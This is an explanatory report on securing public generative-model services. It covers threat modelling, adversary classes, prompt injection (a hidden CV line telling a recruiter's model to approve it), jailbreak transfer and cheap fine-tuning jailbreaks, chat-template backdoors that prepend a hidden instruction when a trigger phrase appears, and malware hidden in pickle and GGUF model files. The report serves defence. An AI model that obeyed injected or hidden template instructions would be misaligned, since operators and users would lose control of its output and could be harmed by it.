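# Security risks of offering a pre-trained generative model as a public web service

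## What a hosted generative model is and who can reach it

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a large collection of examples. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. A hosted generative model is one that somebody runs on a server and opens to other people through a web page or an API (application programming interface, a way for one program to send requests to another). ChatGPT is the best-known example, but a hobbyist's site that draws cartoon faces is also a hosted generative model.

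The operator is whoever runs the service, which may not be whoever trained the model. Many operators start from a pre-trained model, one that was ready to use when they got it, because training a model costs much more than running one. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while the least demanding finished models run on an ordinary laptop.

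A public service lets strangers choose the model's inputs and keep its outputs. Nearly all of them are untrusted users, meaning that they can send requests but the operator cannot assume their intentions are good.

### Three kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. It is trained as two competing neural networks. A generator makes pictures, a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves through the competition. After training, the operator needs only the generator. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, write it as a function, x = G(z), where z is the latent vector and x is the picture. Their test generators took vectors of 100, 256 or 512 numbers, each drawn at random either from a bell curve or evenly from the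 range −1 to 1. The function is deterministic, so the same vector always gives the same picture. Some GANs also take a class label as input, but users do not enter text prompts.

Diffusion models have largely taken the GAN's place. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), they now underlie the leading generators of images, audio and video. In training, software mixes each picture with more and more random noise until nothing of the picture remains, and a neural network learns to undo the damage. In the simplest version the mixture at time t is

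(1 − t) × picture + t × noise,

with t running from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). To generate, the service starts from fresh noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little at each pass. The user's prompt enters as a second input to the network and steers every pass towards a picture that fits the words. *MiniDog* (2026), a generator of dog pictures that its makers trained on four consumer graphics cards, works this way. Like most recent systems it operates on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the result into pixels at the end. The starting noise is again a list of random numbers, so it does the job that the latent vector does in a GAN. The repeated passes cost computing time, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, are among the many researchers trying to get the same quality from a single pass.

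A language model extends text one token at a time, where a token is about a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In Rescorla's example, the most likely word after "four score and seven" is "years". The serving software picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps can produce a whole essay.

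Some APIs return the model's token scores along with the text. These scores are log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. A score of 0 means certainty, about −0.69 means an even chance, and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. OpenAI's guide *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returned the score of each token in the reply and, on request, up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. Anyone who sees these scores learns more about the model than they would from the reply alone.

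### The path of one request

A travel company might have a chat assistant on its site, built on a language model that another firm runs. A customer logs in, asks which of her bookings she can still cancel, and attaches a screenshot of one.

Her question is a small part of what the model receives. The travel company's software assembles a prompt that begins with the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), followed by earlier turns of the conversation, her booking records, perhaps a hotel's cancellation terms, and then her question. The company's server sends this prompt to the model provider with a secret key, and the provider's gateway checks the key and the account's limit on requests. The provider can also help assemble the prompt. Microsoft, which rents out models through its Azure cloud, offers a feature that retrieves material from a data source the customer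 has connected and adds it to the prompt.

The next step is screening by classifiers, which here are models that label a request or an output as allowed or forbidden. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a set of classifiers that check both the prompt and the finished output, for image generators as well as language models. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material on submission, so it scans the customer's screenshot too.

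The model runs on expensive processors shared by many customers, called tenants. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the serving engine combines tokens from different tenants into one batch and stores intermediate results from the beginnings of prompts, so that it can reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. The travel company's system prompt is a natural candidate for reuse because it is identical for all of the company's customers. OpenAI may keep such results for up to 24 hours, encrypted, on the machines that hold the processors.

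Classifiers check the output, and the gateway sends it back. If the developer has given the model tools, the output may be structured text naming a tool, such as a lookup of refund rules, rather than an answer. The travel company's software recognises the format, runs the lookup and submits the result to the model for another pass. Rescorla points out that this can happen without notifying the user, so one question may involve several passes through the model.

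Copies of the exchange remain after the customer receives her reply. The exchange does not change the model's weights, and Microsoft's models store no prompts or outputs, but the service around the model does store them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI judges it necessary to protect its services or other people. Some features save conversations until the customer deletes them. If the scan flags an image as possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review, even if the customer's contract otherwise rules out retention. When Microsoft's monitoring detects signs of misuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for automated review, and authorised employees may then review it too.

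Finally, OpenAI charges for the exchange by multiplying the number of input, cached input and output tokens each by its own rate and adding the results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the travel assistant sends 1,000 new tokens and 2,000 cached ones and gets 800 back, the charge is 1 cent plus 0.2 cents plus 4 cents, or 5.2 cents. The same exchange would have cost about an eighth of a cent on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI also prices its image generators by the token.

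### Who takes part

The travel company has two roles. It is a developer to the model provider, which it pays to build on the API, and the operator to its own customers, who will complain to it when the assistant misbehaves. The traveller is the end user. The hotel is the author of third-party content. The cancellation terms it wrote reach the model even though the hotel has no account with anyone and never sent a request.

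The provider may get the model from a separate supplier, and other suppliers may provide the training data and software. A reseller may sit between the provider and the developer, relaying requests and billing the developer. Zhou and colleagues observe that a reseller's customer cannot verify which model is answering without some additional mechanism.

When a cloud provider resells other companies' models, choosing a different model from the same catalogue can send a customer's data to a different company, which the customer could easily miss. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own machines and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude models are in the same Microsoft catalogue, but according to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site that cites the company's documentation, Microsoft handles identity and billing for them, while Anthropic runs the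 models on infrastructure it manages and processes the prompts.

Rescorla calls the participants in such systems "mutually suspicious" and notes that misbehaviour by any one of them can make the whole system misbehave. The attacks each participant could attempt depend on where the model's weights are stored and who controls each step between the user and the model.

### Four arrangements

In the first arrangement, a company keeps its model's weights secret and sells access through its own API. Outsiders have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. According to Rescorla, all of the most capable models were closed in this sense as of July 2026. Operators choose this arrangement for the control it gives them. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* lists what a central server makes possible, including monitoring, rate limits, filters, and replacing the model without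 changing the applications that use it.

The second arrangement starts from an open-weight model, one whose maker has published the weights. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, all Chinese, are prominent examples. Anyone can download the weights from a model hub (a public site for sharing trained models, such as Hugging Face or Kaggle) and serve the model, though the download carries its own risks. Large firms do this too. Microsoft, for example, hosts models from its catalogue and provides the API, but use of each model remains subject to that model's licence. The weights do not include the maker's filters, so the service lacks them unless the new operator installs them. Users can also download the same files, which gives them white-box access (possession of the weights) and lets them study the model without sending the operator any requests.

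The third arrangement is an application built on another firm's API, like the travel assistant. Its developer writes the system prompt, chooses which documents and tools to connect, and decides who may log in, but cannot inspect the weights or the provider's serving software. The provider's screening applies, and the developer can add more. The developer can also bear some responsibility for how the application is used. OpenAI makes customers who have opted out of its normal logging responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies.

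In the fourth, part of the model runs on the user's device. Pasquini and colleagues found in 2019 that web applications built on GANs often ran the generator in the user's browser to reduce the load on the server, which might then do little more than store and display the pictures people made. Google's primer describes the practice as more common for smaller models and for products that must work offline or respond very fast. It saves the operator money but gives users the weights. Users also control the code that generates the output and can remove any check that runs only in the browser, so the operator can rely only on what its own server verifies.

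### Differences from an ordinary web service

Like a bank's website or an online shop, a hosted model takes input from strangers, and the same precautions apply, including passwords, encryption and quick fixes for software flaws. A hosted model differs from those sites in three ways, though the extent of each difference depends on the kind of generator.

A language model receives instructions and data through a single channel. By contrast, a web application can send a database the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model only ever predicts the "next token" from everything that came before. A job applicant can therefore hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve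 it, and the model may comply. Providers do train their models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a chain of command in which some of the company's rules bind developers and users alike, while others are defaults that they may change. But following this ranking is a trained tendency, and Zhou and colleagues stress that nothing in current models enforces the boundary. A plain GAN does not have this problem because its input is a list of numbers.

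The operator of a hosted generative model cannot list its outputs in advance, whereas a programmer who writes an online shop knows roughly which pages it can display. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible replies of twenty tokens, and because it picks tokens at random, the same prompt can produce different replies. A GAN produces the same picture each time it is given the same input, but it too has far more possible pictures than anyone could look through, so testing can cover only a sample of either model's outputs. Rescorla concludes that a system that behaved properly in every test may still misbehave in use, and more readily when someone is choosing inputs to make it misbehave.

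The remaining difference is cost. Sending one more copy of a web page costs its owner almost nothing, but every reply or picture takes time on scarce processors, and a diffusion model typically runs its network several times for each image. Users can raise the cost considerably by sending a long document or asking for a long answer. A shop that offers its assistant free of charge pays the full amount, which is $5,200 for 100,000 such exchanges at the 5.2 cents each worked out above.

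## Writing the threat model

A threat model states in writing what a service protects, who might attack it, and what those attackers can send, see and afford. An operator needs one because every defence works against some attackers and not others. A daily limit on requests slows down a stranger with a free account, but it doesn't protect against a model file that somebody altered before the operator downloaded it.

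Zhou and colleagues observe that papers on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its operator forbids) assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while papers on encrypted computation assume a provider who snoops. Few papers relate these assumptions, so an operator can easily adopt a defence designed for a different adversary. Zhou and colleagues propose a single scheme of six kinds of asset, five trust boundaries, six classes of adversary and six security goals. They designed it for language models, but most of it also applies to image models.

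Suppose a small firm runs a website that draws pictures from written prompts and writes captions for pictures people upload. One open-weight model does both jobs, on processors the firm rents from a cloud company. Free accounts get a few pictures a day, and businesses pay for an API.

### What the firm could lose

The assets in the scheme are the model, the application around it, user data, training data, the model's behaviour and the service's resources. For this firm, the weights hardly count as an asset, because anyone can download them. The only part of the model the firm can lose is what it added, such as an adapter (a small file of extra weights) that it trained on its own illustrations. The uploads matter more than the firm might expect, since they may show children, medical documents or customers' unannounced products. Processor time is also an asset, and free accounts let anyone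 use some of it.

Protecting these things means meeting six goals. Model and application confidentiality means keeping the operator's weights and instructions private, and user and data confidentiality means keeping prompts, uploads and training data private. Behavioural integrity means that the model follows the operator's policy, for example by not producing forbidden pictures. Service integrity means that customers get the model they agreed to and are billed as agreed, and that the files the operator loads run no undeclared code. Availability and cost means keeping the service running and its costs under control, for example when a bot requests 50,000 free pictures overnight. Accountability and provenance means that somebody can later establish where an output came from.

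### Where trust ends

A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties who have no reason to trust each other. The most obvious one lies between the client and the interface, where prompts and uploads come in and pictures, captions and response times go out. The second lies between tenants. The third runs through the model's own input and separates the operator's instructions, the user's words and material from outsiders. The fourth lies between customer and provider, where the customer hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how much it used. The operator has to consider this boundary from both sides, because it is a provider to its own customers and a customer of the cloud company. The fifth separates the operator from its suppliers of weights, software and training data.

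Zhou and colleagues define each adversary by the boundaries it crosses and the access it has. For the firm, the result might look like this:

| Adversary | Access and budget | Aim | Likely harm | First control | Sign that the control is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Sends prompts and uploads; sees pictures, captions and response times. Has a free account or a few dollars of API credit | Get forbidden pictures, or unlimited free ones | Abusive or illegal pictures from the firm's servers; a large processor bill | Screen prompts and pictures; cap each account's use and the firm's daily spending | Staff find forbidden pictures in a random sample that passed the screen; free sign-ups jump for no clear reason |
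| Customization user | None at present. Would need uploads or ratings that reach training | Weaken the model's refusals permanently | A model that breaks policy for every customer | Keep uploads and ratings out of training | A new model version fails refusal tests that the old one passed |
| Content injector | Puts text into a picture that someone else uploads. Needs no account | Control the caption | A false or abusive caption on a customer's site | Give the captioning model no secrets or tools; treat captions as untrusted text | Captions follow instructions that staff planted in test pictures |
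| Side-channel observer | Times its own requests on shared machines, or watches encrypted traffic; sees no content | Work out another customer's prompts | A leaked product name or campaign | Keep a separate cache for each customer | A prompt from one test account speeds up the same prompt from another |
| Provider or intermediary | The cloud company controls the machines; a reseller sees whatever it relays | Read data, or swap in a cheaper model | Leaked uploads; customers who blame the firm for bad pictures | Keep few logs; bind resellers by contract | Fixed test prompts give different results through a reseller |
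| Supply-chain attacker | Publishes weights, adapters or software that the firm downloads. Needs no account | Run code on the server, or plant a hidden trigger | Loss of keys, customer data and the server | Load only file formats that cannot carry code, on an isolated machine | The model server opens network connections it has no use for |

The customization row is nearly empty because the firm doesn't train on anything customers send. It still belongs in the document because a popular feature such as "train the model on your own style" would fill it immediately. Attacks through customization can be very cheap. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers jailbroke GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, by uploading 10 harmful examples through the company's fine-tuning service, at a cost of less than $0.20.

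The classes are not in order of strength, and one person can belong to several. Attacks can also combine them. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a web page plants instructions in an application's input, the application sends its private context to the attacker, another tenant recovers the system prompt from cache timing, and a reseller quietly switches to a cheaper model. Testing a defence at only one of those boundaries shows little about the security of the whole system.

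The threat model could include a row for the model itself. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security firm NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) advises architects to treat a language model as a potential threat actor and to deny it anything they would not give an attacker. The advice also applies to image generators. If a service puts a fixed phrase about flowering valleys in front of every prompt, a user can add enough other words to outweigh it, so the phrase cannot serve as an access control. The captioning model should have no way to read one customer's uploads while it answers another customer.

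### Ranking the harms

The firm cannot work on six rows at once. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) applies STRIDE to several language-model deployments. STRIDE is a Microsoft checklist whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The paper then scores each threat with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates severity from 0 to 10. For a cloud application, an attack that gets the application to run malicious code scores 7.1, a leak of sensitive data 6.5 and a service outage 5.3. In the scenario for developing a chatbot, an impostor supplying software to the developers scores higher, at 8.9.

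These numbers are a starting point. Moia and colleagues concede that the scoring system doesn't capture how much the insider threat grows when another company owns the machines. It also measures how severe a flaw is but not how often people will try to exploit it. Forbidden pictures probably come first for the firm, because any user can try to generate them and attempts will begin almost immediately. A malicious model file is much rarer but comes next because the firm could lose everything on the server. Runaway cost is common, but a hard spending cap limits it. Cache timing attacks can wait a little because they require a skilled attacker and expose only a few prompts at a time.

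*Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) adds two useful columns to a table of this kind, one for the team that handles each type of abuse and one for the consequences of missing it. For instance, the platform team handles bot farms, and the lawyers handle distillation attacks (mass collection of outputs to train another model). In a small firm, the same person may handle all of them, but every row should still have a name in it.

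Lee's experiment also helps explain why the last column of the firm's table relies on staged tests, which use planted instructions and pairs of test accounts. No public dataset of real abuse exists, so Lee simulated one and trained a detector to separate malicious sessions from honest ones. Lee scored the detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 only if the detector can catch every malicious session without a false alarm. The detector scored 0.993 against the true labels, but only 0.313 against the late and partly wrong labels that a real abuse team would have. The size of the gap depends on how Lee built the simulation, but it is believable that such labels would lower the score. An operator who judges a control by its own abuse records may therefore be measuring mostly the quality of those records. Staged tests avoid this problem because the firm knows the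 right answer in advance.

### Rehearsing on a private copy

The firm's service gives users only black-box access, but because the model is open-weight, they can download a copy and practise at home.

This matters because an attacker who has the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would raise or lower the probability of a particular output, and keep the changes that help. Through an API, the attacker has to guess and look at the result. In 2023 Zou and other researchers used open models to compute strings of text that, when added to a forbidden request, made the model likely to begin by agreeing. They then tried the strings on models whose weights they did not have. Zhou and colleagues report that the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% of the time on GPT-4. Those models are long out of date, and the figures don't measure how well the attack works on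 current ones, but they do show that an attack developed on one model can work on another. An attacker targeting the firm can develop the attack on the same model the firm uses. Attackers can also use the weights to compute the latent vectors that force some image generators to produce out-domain examples (outputs unlike anything in their training data).

Rehearsal weakens several controls in the table. The attacker's failed attempts happen on a private machine, where they don't trigger limits, appear in the firm's logs or get an account banned, so the firm may see only the attempt that works.

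An attacker may be able to identify the model even if the service keeps its name secret. Zhou and colleagues describe a tool called LLMmap that identifies the language model behind a service by sending it eight chosen queries. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even without access to the system prompt.

The attacker still lacks whatever the firm added, including its screening, private adapter, instructions and account checks. If the screen is also a public download, the attacker can test attacks on it too. This is a fair reason to keep at least one layer of screening private, though anyone who queries a private screen still gets a yes or no. The firm can also test attacks itself before launch.

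### Where the research is thin

An operator will find far more defences for some rows than for others. Zhou and colleagues measured this imbalance across 120 studies, of which 52 present attacks, 18 are measurements or benchmarks and 50 propose defences. They kept 91 of the 2,316 records returned by their database searches and found the other 29 studies through citation trails and targeted searches. One researcher labelled every study by goal, adversary and layer of the service, and a second independently labelled a random 30 as a check.

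Behavioural integrity, which includes jailbreaks and prompt injection, appears in 53 studies (44.2%). Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability appear in 16 combined (13.3%). None of the 50 defences targets cost attacks or supply-chain attackers, and only one addresses the side-channel observer. Researchers included a production service in 64.3% of the attack and measurement studies, compared with 30% of the defence studies.

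Defences may exist even where the sample contains none. Spending caps and rate limits are ordinary engineering, and few people write papers about them. Lee argues that model services can use much of the toolkit that payment networks use against card fraud. There is little published evidence on how well such controls hold up against a determined attacker, so the firm will probably have to test them itself.

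The sample is also limited to language models, so it omits attacks on image generators. Zhou and colleagues aimed for full coverage of every topic except behavioural integrity, which has the largest literature. They included only representative papers on that topic, so 44.2% probably understates its real share. They searched for papers up to June 2026, but recent papers are under-represented, and they treat the counts for neglected topics as lower bounds.

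### What the public checklists cover

Several organisations publish lists that an operator can check a threat model against. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026). MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques and of mitigations (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). The Generative AI Profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers managing risk across an organisation and is less specific about attacks.

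Zhou and colleagues compared all three with their six goals, using OWASP's 2025 edition. OWASP and ATLAS both cover confidentiality, behaviour and resource abuse, but they cover service integrity only in part, through entries on malicious components. Zhou and colleagues match neither to accountability. NIST's profile, by contrast, has specific actions for tracing content but does not list resource abuse as a risk. The firm would miss the overnight bot if it used only NIST, and would find no reason to label the pictures if it used only OWASP.

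The new OWASP edition changes the order of the risks more than the risks themselves. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information keep the top two places. Excessive agency, meaning that a model has more permissions than its job requires, rises from sixth to third, and unbounded consumption rises from tenth to sixth. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the team also collected records of 7,714 incidents and found 6,639 detailed enough to sort, the project's co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security company. The ranking still does not simply follow how often incidents occur. Prompt injection is first largely because of expert judgement, as the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest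 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* indicates. That may be reasonable, since a successful injection can easily go unnoticed.

Formal methods for finding threats can miss some of them. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three such methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They drew the system as a diagram of processes and data flows, ran each method on the parts that used a language model, and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list. All three methods found data leaks, poisoning and resource exhaustion. Two found prompt injection, but the third, an adaptation of STRIDE, did not. None found supply-chain risks, excessive agency, unsafe handling of outputs, leaks of the system prompt or misinformation.

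Seven of the company's developers rated the methods and preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one with software support. They based their ratings on a report of the results and had not used the methods. The study covered only one system, and some of the researchers worked for the company, so its results don't establish how the methods rank in general. All three methods missed the supply chain, so a firm that downloads its model from a public site should add a row for supply chain threats by hand.

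### When the operator is the adversary

The firm's customers also need a threat model, and it should include the firm as a possible attacker. The firm could save money by secretly running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or by rounding the model's weights to fewer digits (quantization). Customers might not notice, because they see only the output.

Zhou and colleagues define honest service with two conditions, which must hold for every request x:

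D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, M\*(x) is the distribution of answers the promised model would give, and S(x) is the distribution the service actually gives. D measures the distance between them, and ε is a small allowance for harmless numerical differences. In the second condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price formula, and c is the bill. Secretly swapping the model violates the first condition and overcounting tokens violates the second, but a user can't detect either from a single answer.

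A large enough sample of answers can reveal a swap. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text from commercial services with text from the weights that Meta had published for its Llama models. To score the similarity of two texts, they counted the positions at which both had the same character. They then calculated

distance = (average similarity within the service's texts) + (average similarity within the reference texts) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups).

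If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. In simulations with about ten samples per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time.

In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves one model) from nine companies. Eleven gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's weights, whether those were run at full or 16-bit precision. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's. On one measure, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model was as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

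A failed test does not prove fraud. Quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings can all change the output, and at the time only two of the nine companies disclosed any such change. *AgentProv* (2026) later found that text-based audits can wrongly flag honest providers who merely add a system prompt, and *API-TAIL* (2026) argues against comparing a service with only one reference set-up. Reduced precision is also easier to detect in some models than in others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) perfectly separated two precisions of one model from eight samples of text, but did little better than chance on another model.

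The evidence is worse for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed models without documenting where it comes from. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is running but not proof, and that it does not establish the seller's intent.

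Customers can now check very cheaply whether a service is running the model it claims to. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks the service to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Different models tend to favour different items, and 250 requests, at an estimated total cost of $0.003 to $0.048, are usually enough to detect a full substitution. But a dishonest reseller that recognises the test can send those requests to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. None of these statistical tests can verify the bill. If the model is closed and customers have no trusted endpoint for comparison, they can only check whether the service has changed since an earlier date.

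The firm's customers are better placed to audit the service, because the original weights are public and anyone with suitable hardware can produce reference pictures and captions. Access to the weights also helps an attacker rehearse. Gao and colleagues tested only text and left image generators to future work, so a customer would have to adapt the method for pictures. The firm can make such checks fairer by publishing the exact model version, its precision and any adapter or fixed prompt text it adds, and by announcing any changes.

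## Choosing and loading a model from a public hub

The firm can vouch for the model version it publishes only if it checked the files before loading them. On Hugging Face, the largest model hub, each model is stored in a repository, a folder of files that its owner can change at any time. Besides the weights, the folder usually holds a configuration file and the vocabulary for turning text into tokens. For a language model, it usually also holds a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the single text the model reads. Some repositories also include Python code. An attacker needs to control only one of these files, and the weights are rarely the easiest one to use.

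### Where a model package can carry harm

Python's standard tool for saving objects to a file is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and some of the instructions call functions by name. Normally those functions rebuild tables of numbers, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands instead. The commands run as soon as somebody loads the file, with all the permissions of the loading program. PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks, traditionally saves models as pickles inside an archive. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) found that over 55% of the models on Hugging Face in July 2024 used pickle or a closely related format.

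Custom code files let a model's author run code more openly, without exploiting a software flaw. If the standard loading library doesn't include the model's design, the model's configuration file can point to Python files in the same folder that define it. The library runs these files only if the operator turns on an option named trust_remote_code. The author's code can then run before any weights load.

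Chat templates affect what the model reads. Most are in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops, and the serving software runs the template on every request. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe an attacker who downloads a model, edits its template and uploads the result. If T(m) is the text that the honest template makes from a conversation m, the altered template T′ gives

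T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase τ,

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

Here π is a hidden instruction that the template places before the operator's system prompt. It never appears in the chat window, and a filter on users' messages can't catch it because it isn't in those messages.

Some files can also hold bytes that no loader reads. GGUF is a single-file format for language models, popular for compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Its header lists where each table of numbers begins and ends, and loading software reads those ranges and ignores everything else. An attacker can therefore append a program after the last table without changing how the model works. The program does nothing until something extracts and starts it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a campaign in which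 the chat template added an instruction to begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted that command into a Windows terminal would unpack and start the hidden program.

The three main formats differ in which of these routes they leave open:

| | Pickle | GGUF | safetensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What loading does | Follows instructions that can call functions | Reads settings, the template and numbers | Reads numbers |
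| Code on loading | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | Not by design | Not by design |
| Chat template | In a separate file | Inside the model file | In a separate file |
| Unread bytes at the end | An attacker hardly needs them | Loaders ignore them | The loader rejects the file |

Zhao and colleagues rated GGUF secure in 2024 because it had no known way to inject code. That was reasonable at the time, but researchers have since shown that a template in a GGUF file can do harm without escaping from the template language. Zhao and colleagues also rated NumPy's array files secure, but two years later other researchers found malicious ones, because these files can contain pickled objects if the loader allows it. Even the safetensors format doesn't guarantee that the weights are free of hidden malware. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 experiment that wrote malware into the least significant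 bits of the weights.

### How common malicious models are

Three scans of Hugging Face give very different rates. Zhao and colleagues checked a copy of the hub at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, for three months and found 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle formats and 15 in files for the Keras software library. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a scan that loaded and ran new uploads under observation. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's project Malspark searched every public repository for poisoned templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories in that scan.

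| Scan | Repositories or models | Malicious | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, to July 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 129 |
| Ali and Case, uploads of 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 390 |
| Ali and Case, continued to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 468 |
| Düzgün, all public repositories | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Düzgün, GGUF repositories only | 226,310 | 5 | 22 |

Many of the models counted as malicious in the first three rows are researchers' experiments that prove a point and do no damage. Ali and Case classify only two of their first 41 malicious models as real-world malware, a rate of 19 per million. If the firm tried 100 models at random, its chance of getting at least one malicious model would be about 4% at a rate of 390 per million and about 0.015% at 1.5 per million.

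The low figure understates the risk. Düzgün counted only what was still online on one day, and only one family of attack, which excludes pickles and custom code. The denominator also includes many repositories that hardly anyone downloads, whereas operators choose from search results and popularity lists, where attackers try to appear. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, but HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a single fake that had over 200,000 before Hugging Face removed it in May. One person or program can download a file many times, so downloads don't equal victims, but they are a more useful measure for an operator than the number of repositories. A firm that takes its files only from the model's maker probably faces less risk than any row suggests.

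Datasets carry a similar risk. Of the 176,386 datasets that Zhao and colleagues checked, 6,578 came with a loading script, a program that at the time ran automatically when somebody loaded the data. Nine of the scripts were malicious, including one that stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Hugging Face was then planning to require users to enable such scripts explicitly. The picture firm could download a malicious script along with the public photographs it uses to test its captions.

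### Checking a model before it reaches customers

The firm should first check who published the model. It should start at the maker's website and follow the link to the hub, because a search on the hub also finds imitations. The fake in May copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter, including almost all of its description, under a similar-looking name, and its folder included a script that fetched password-stealing software. Checking the publisher would have exposed it. The check fails if the attacker controls the real account. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who use leaked access tokens to enter reputable accounts, or register names that well-known organisations have abandoned. The check is also harder to apply to GGUF files, because makers usually release full-size weights and leave volunteers to produce the compressed versions. The firm can avoid depending on a volunteer by converting the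 official weights itself.

Next, the firm should pin an exact version. The hub identifies each version of a repository by a hash computed from its contents, and loading software can use the hash to fetch that version instead of the latest one. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that two of the models Düzgün found had clean templates when an account named Mir2k uploaded them, and that the account replaced the templates on 26 November, a few days after creating the repositories. A firm that had pinned the earlier version would have kept the clean template. But its copy would still have contained the hidden Windows program, because a hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was computed.

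The third consideration is the file format. If the maker offers safetensors files, the firm should use those and delete any pickles from its copy so that no program loads them by accident. This prevents attacks through pickles but not attacks by other routes. If only pickles are available, the firm should keep the default setting in PyTorch 2.6 and later, which loads only weights and a few simple types. A stricter approach is to let each pickle call only the functions its type of model needs. In Ali and Case's comparison, PickleBall, a tool that works this way, blocked all 84 malicious files but also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

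The firm should then refuse bundled code by leaving trust_remote_code off, which would have stopped the largest campaign of the autumn. The security company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts, according to the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026). The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. The most popular had 28,412 downloads and contained no model, only a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software and disguised it as a system process. Some variants also gave the attacker remote control. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000.

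If a model needs custom code, someone at the firm has to read the code and pin the version they read. Otherwise the firm should pick another model. Refusing custom code doesn't protect against flaws in the loading software. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported one such flaw in June that let malicious models run code. The firm therefore has to install updates promptly and still treat loading any model as dangerous.

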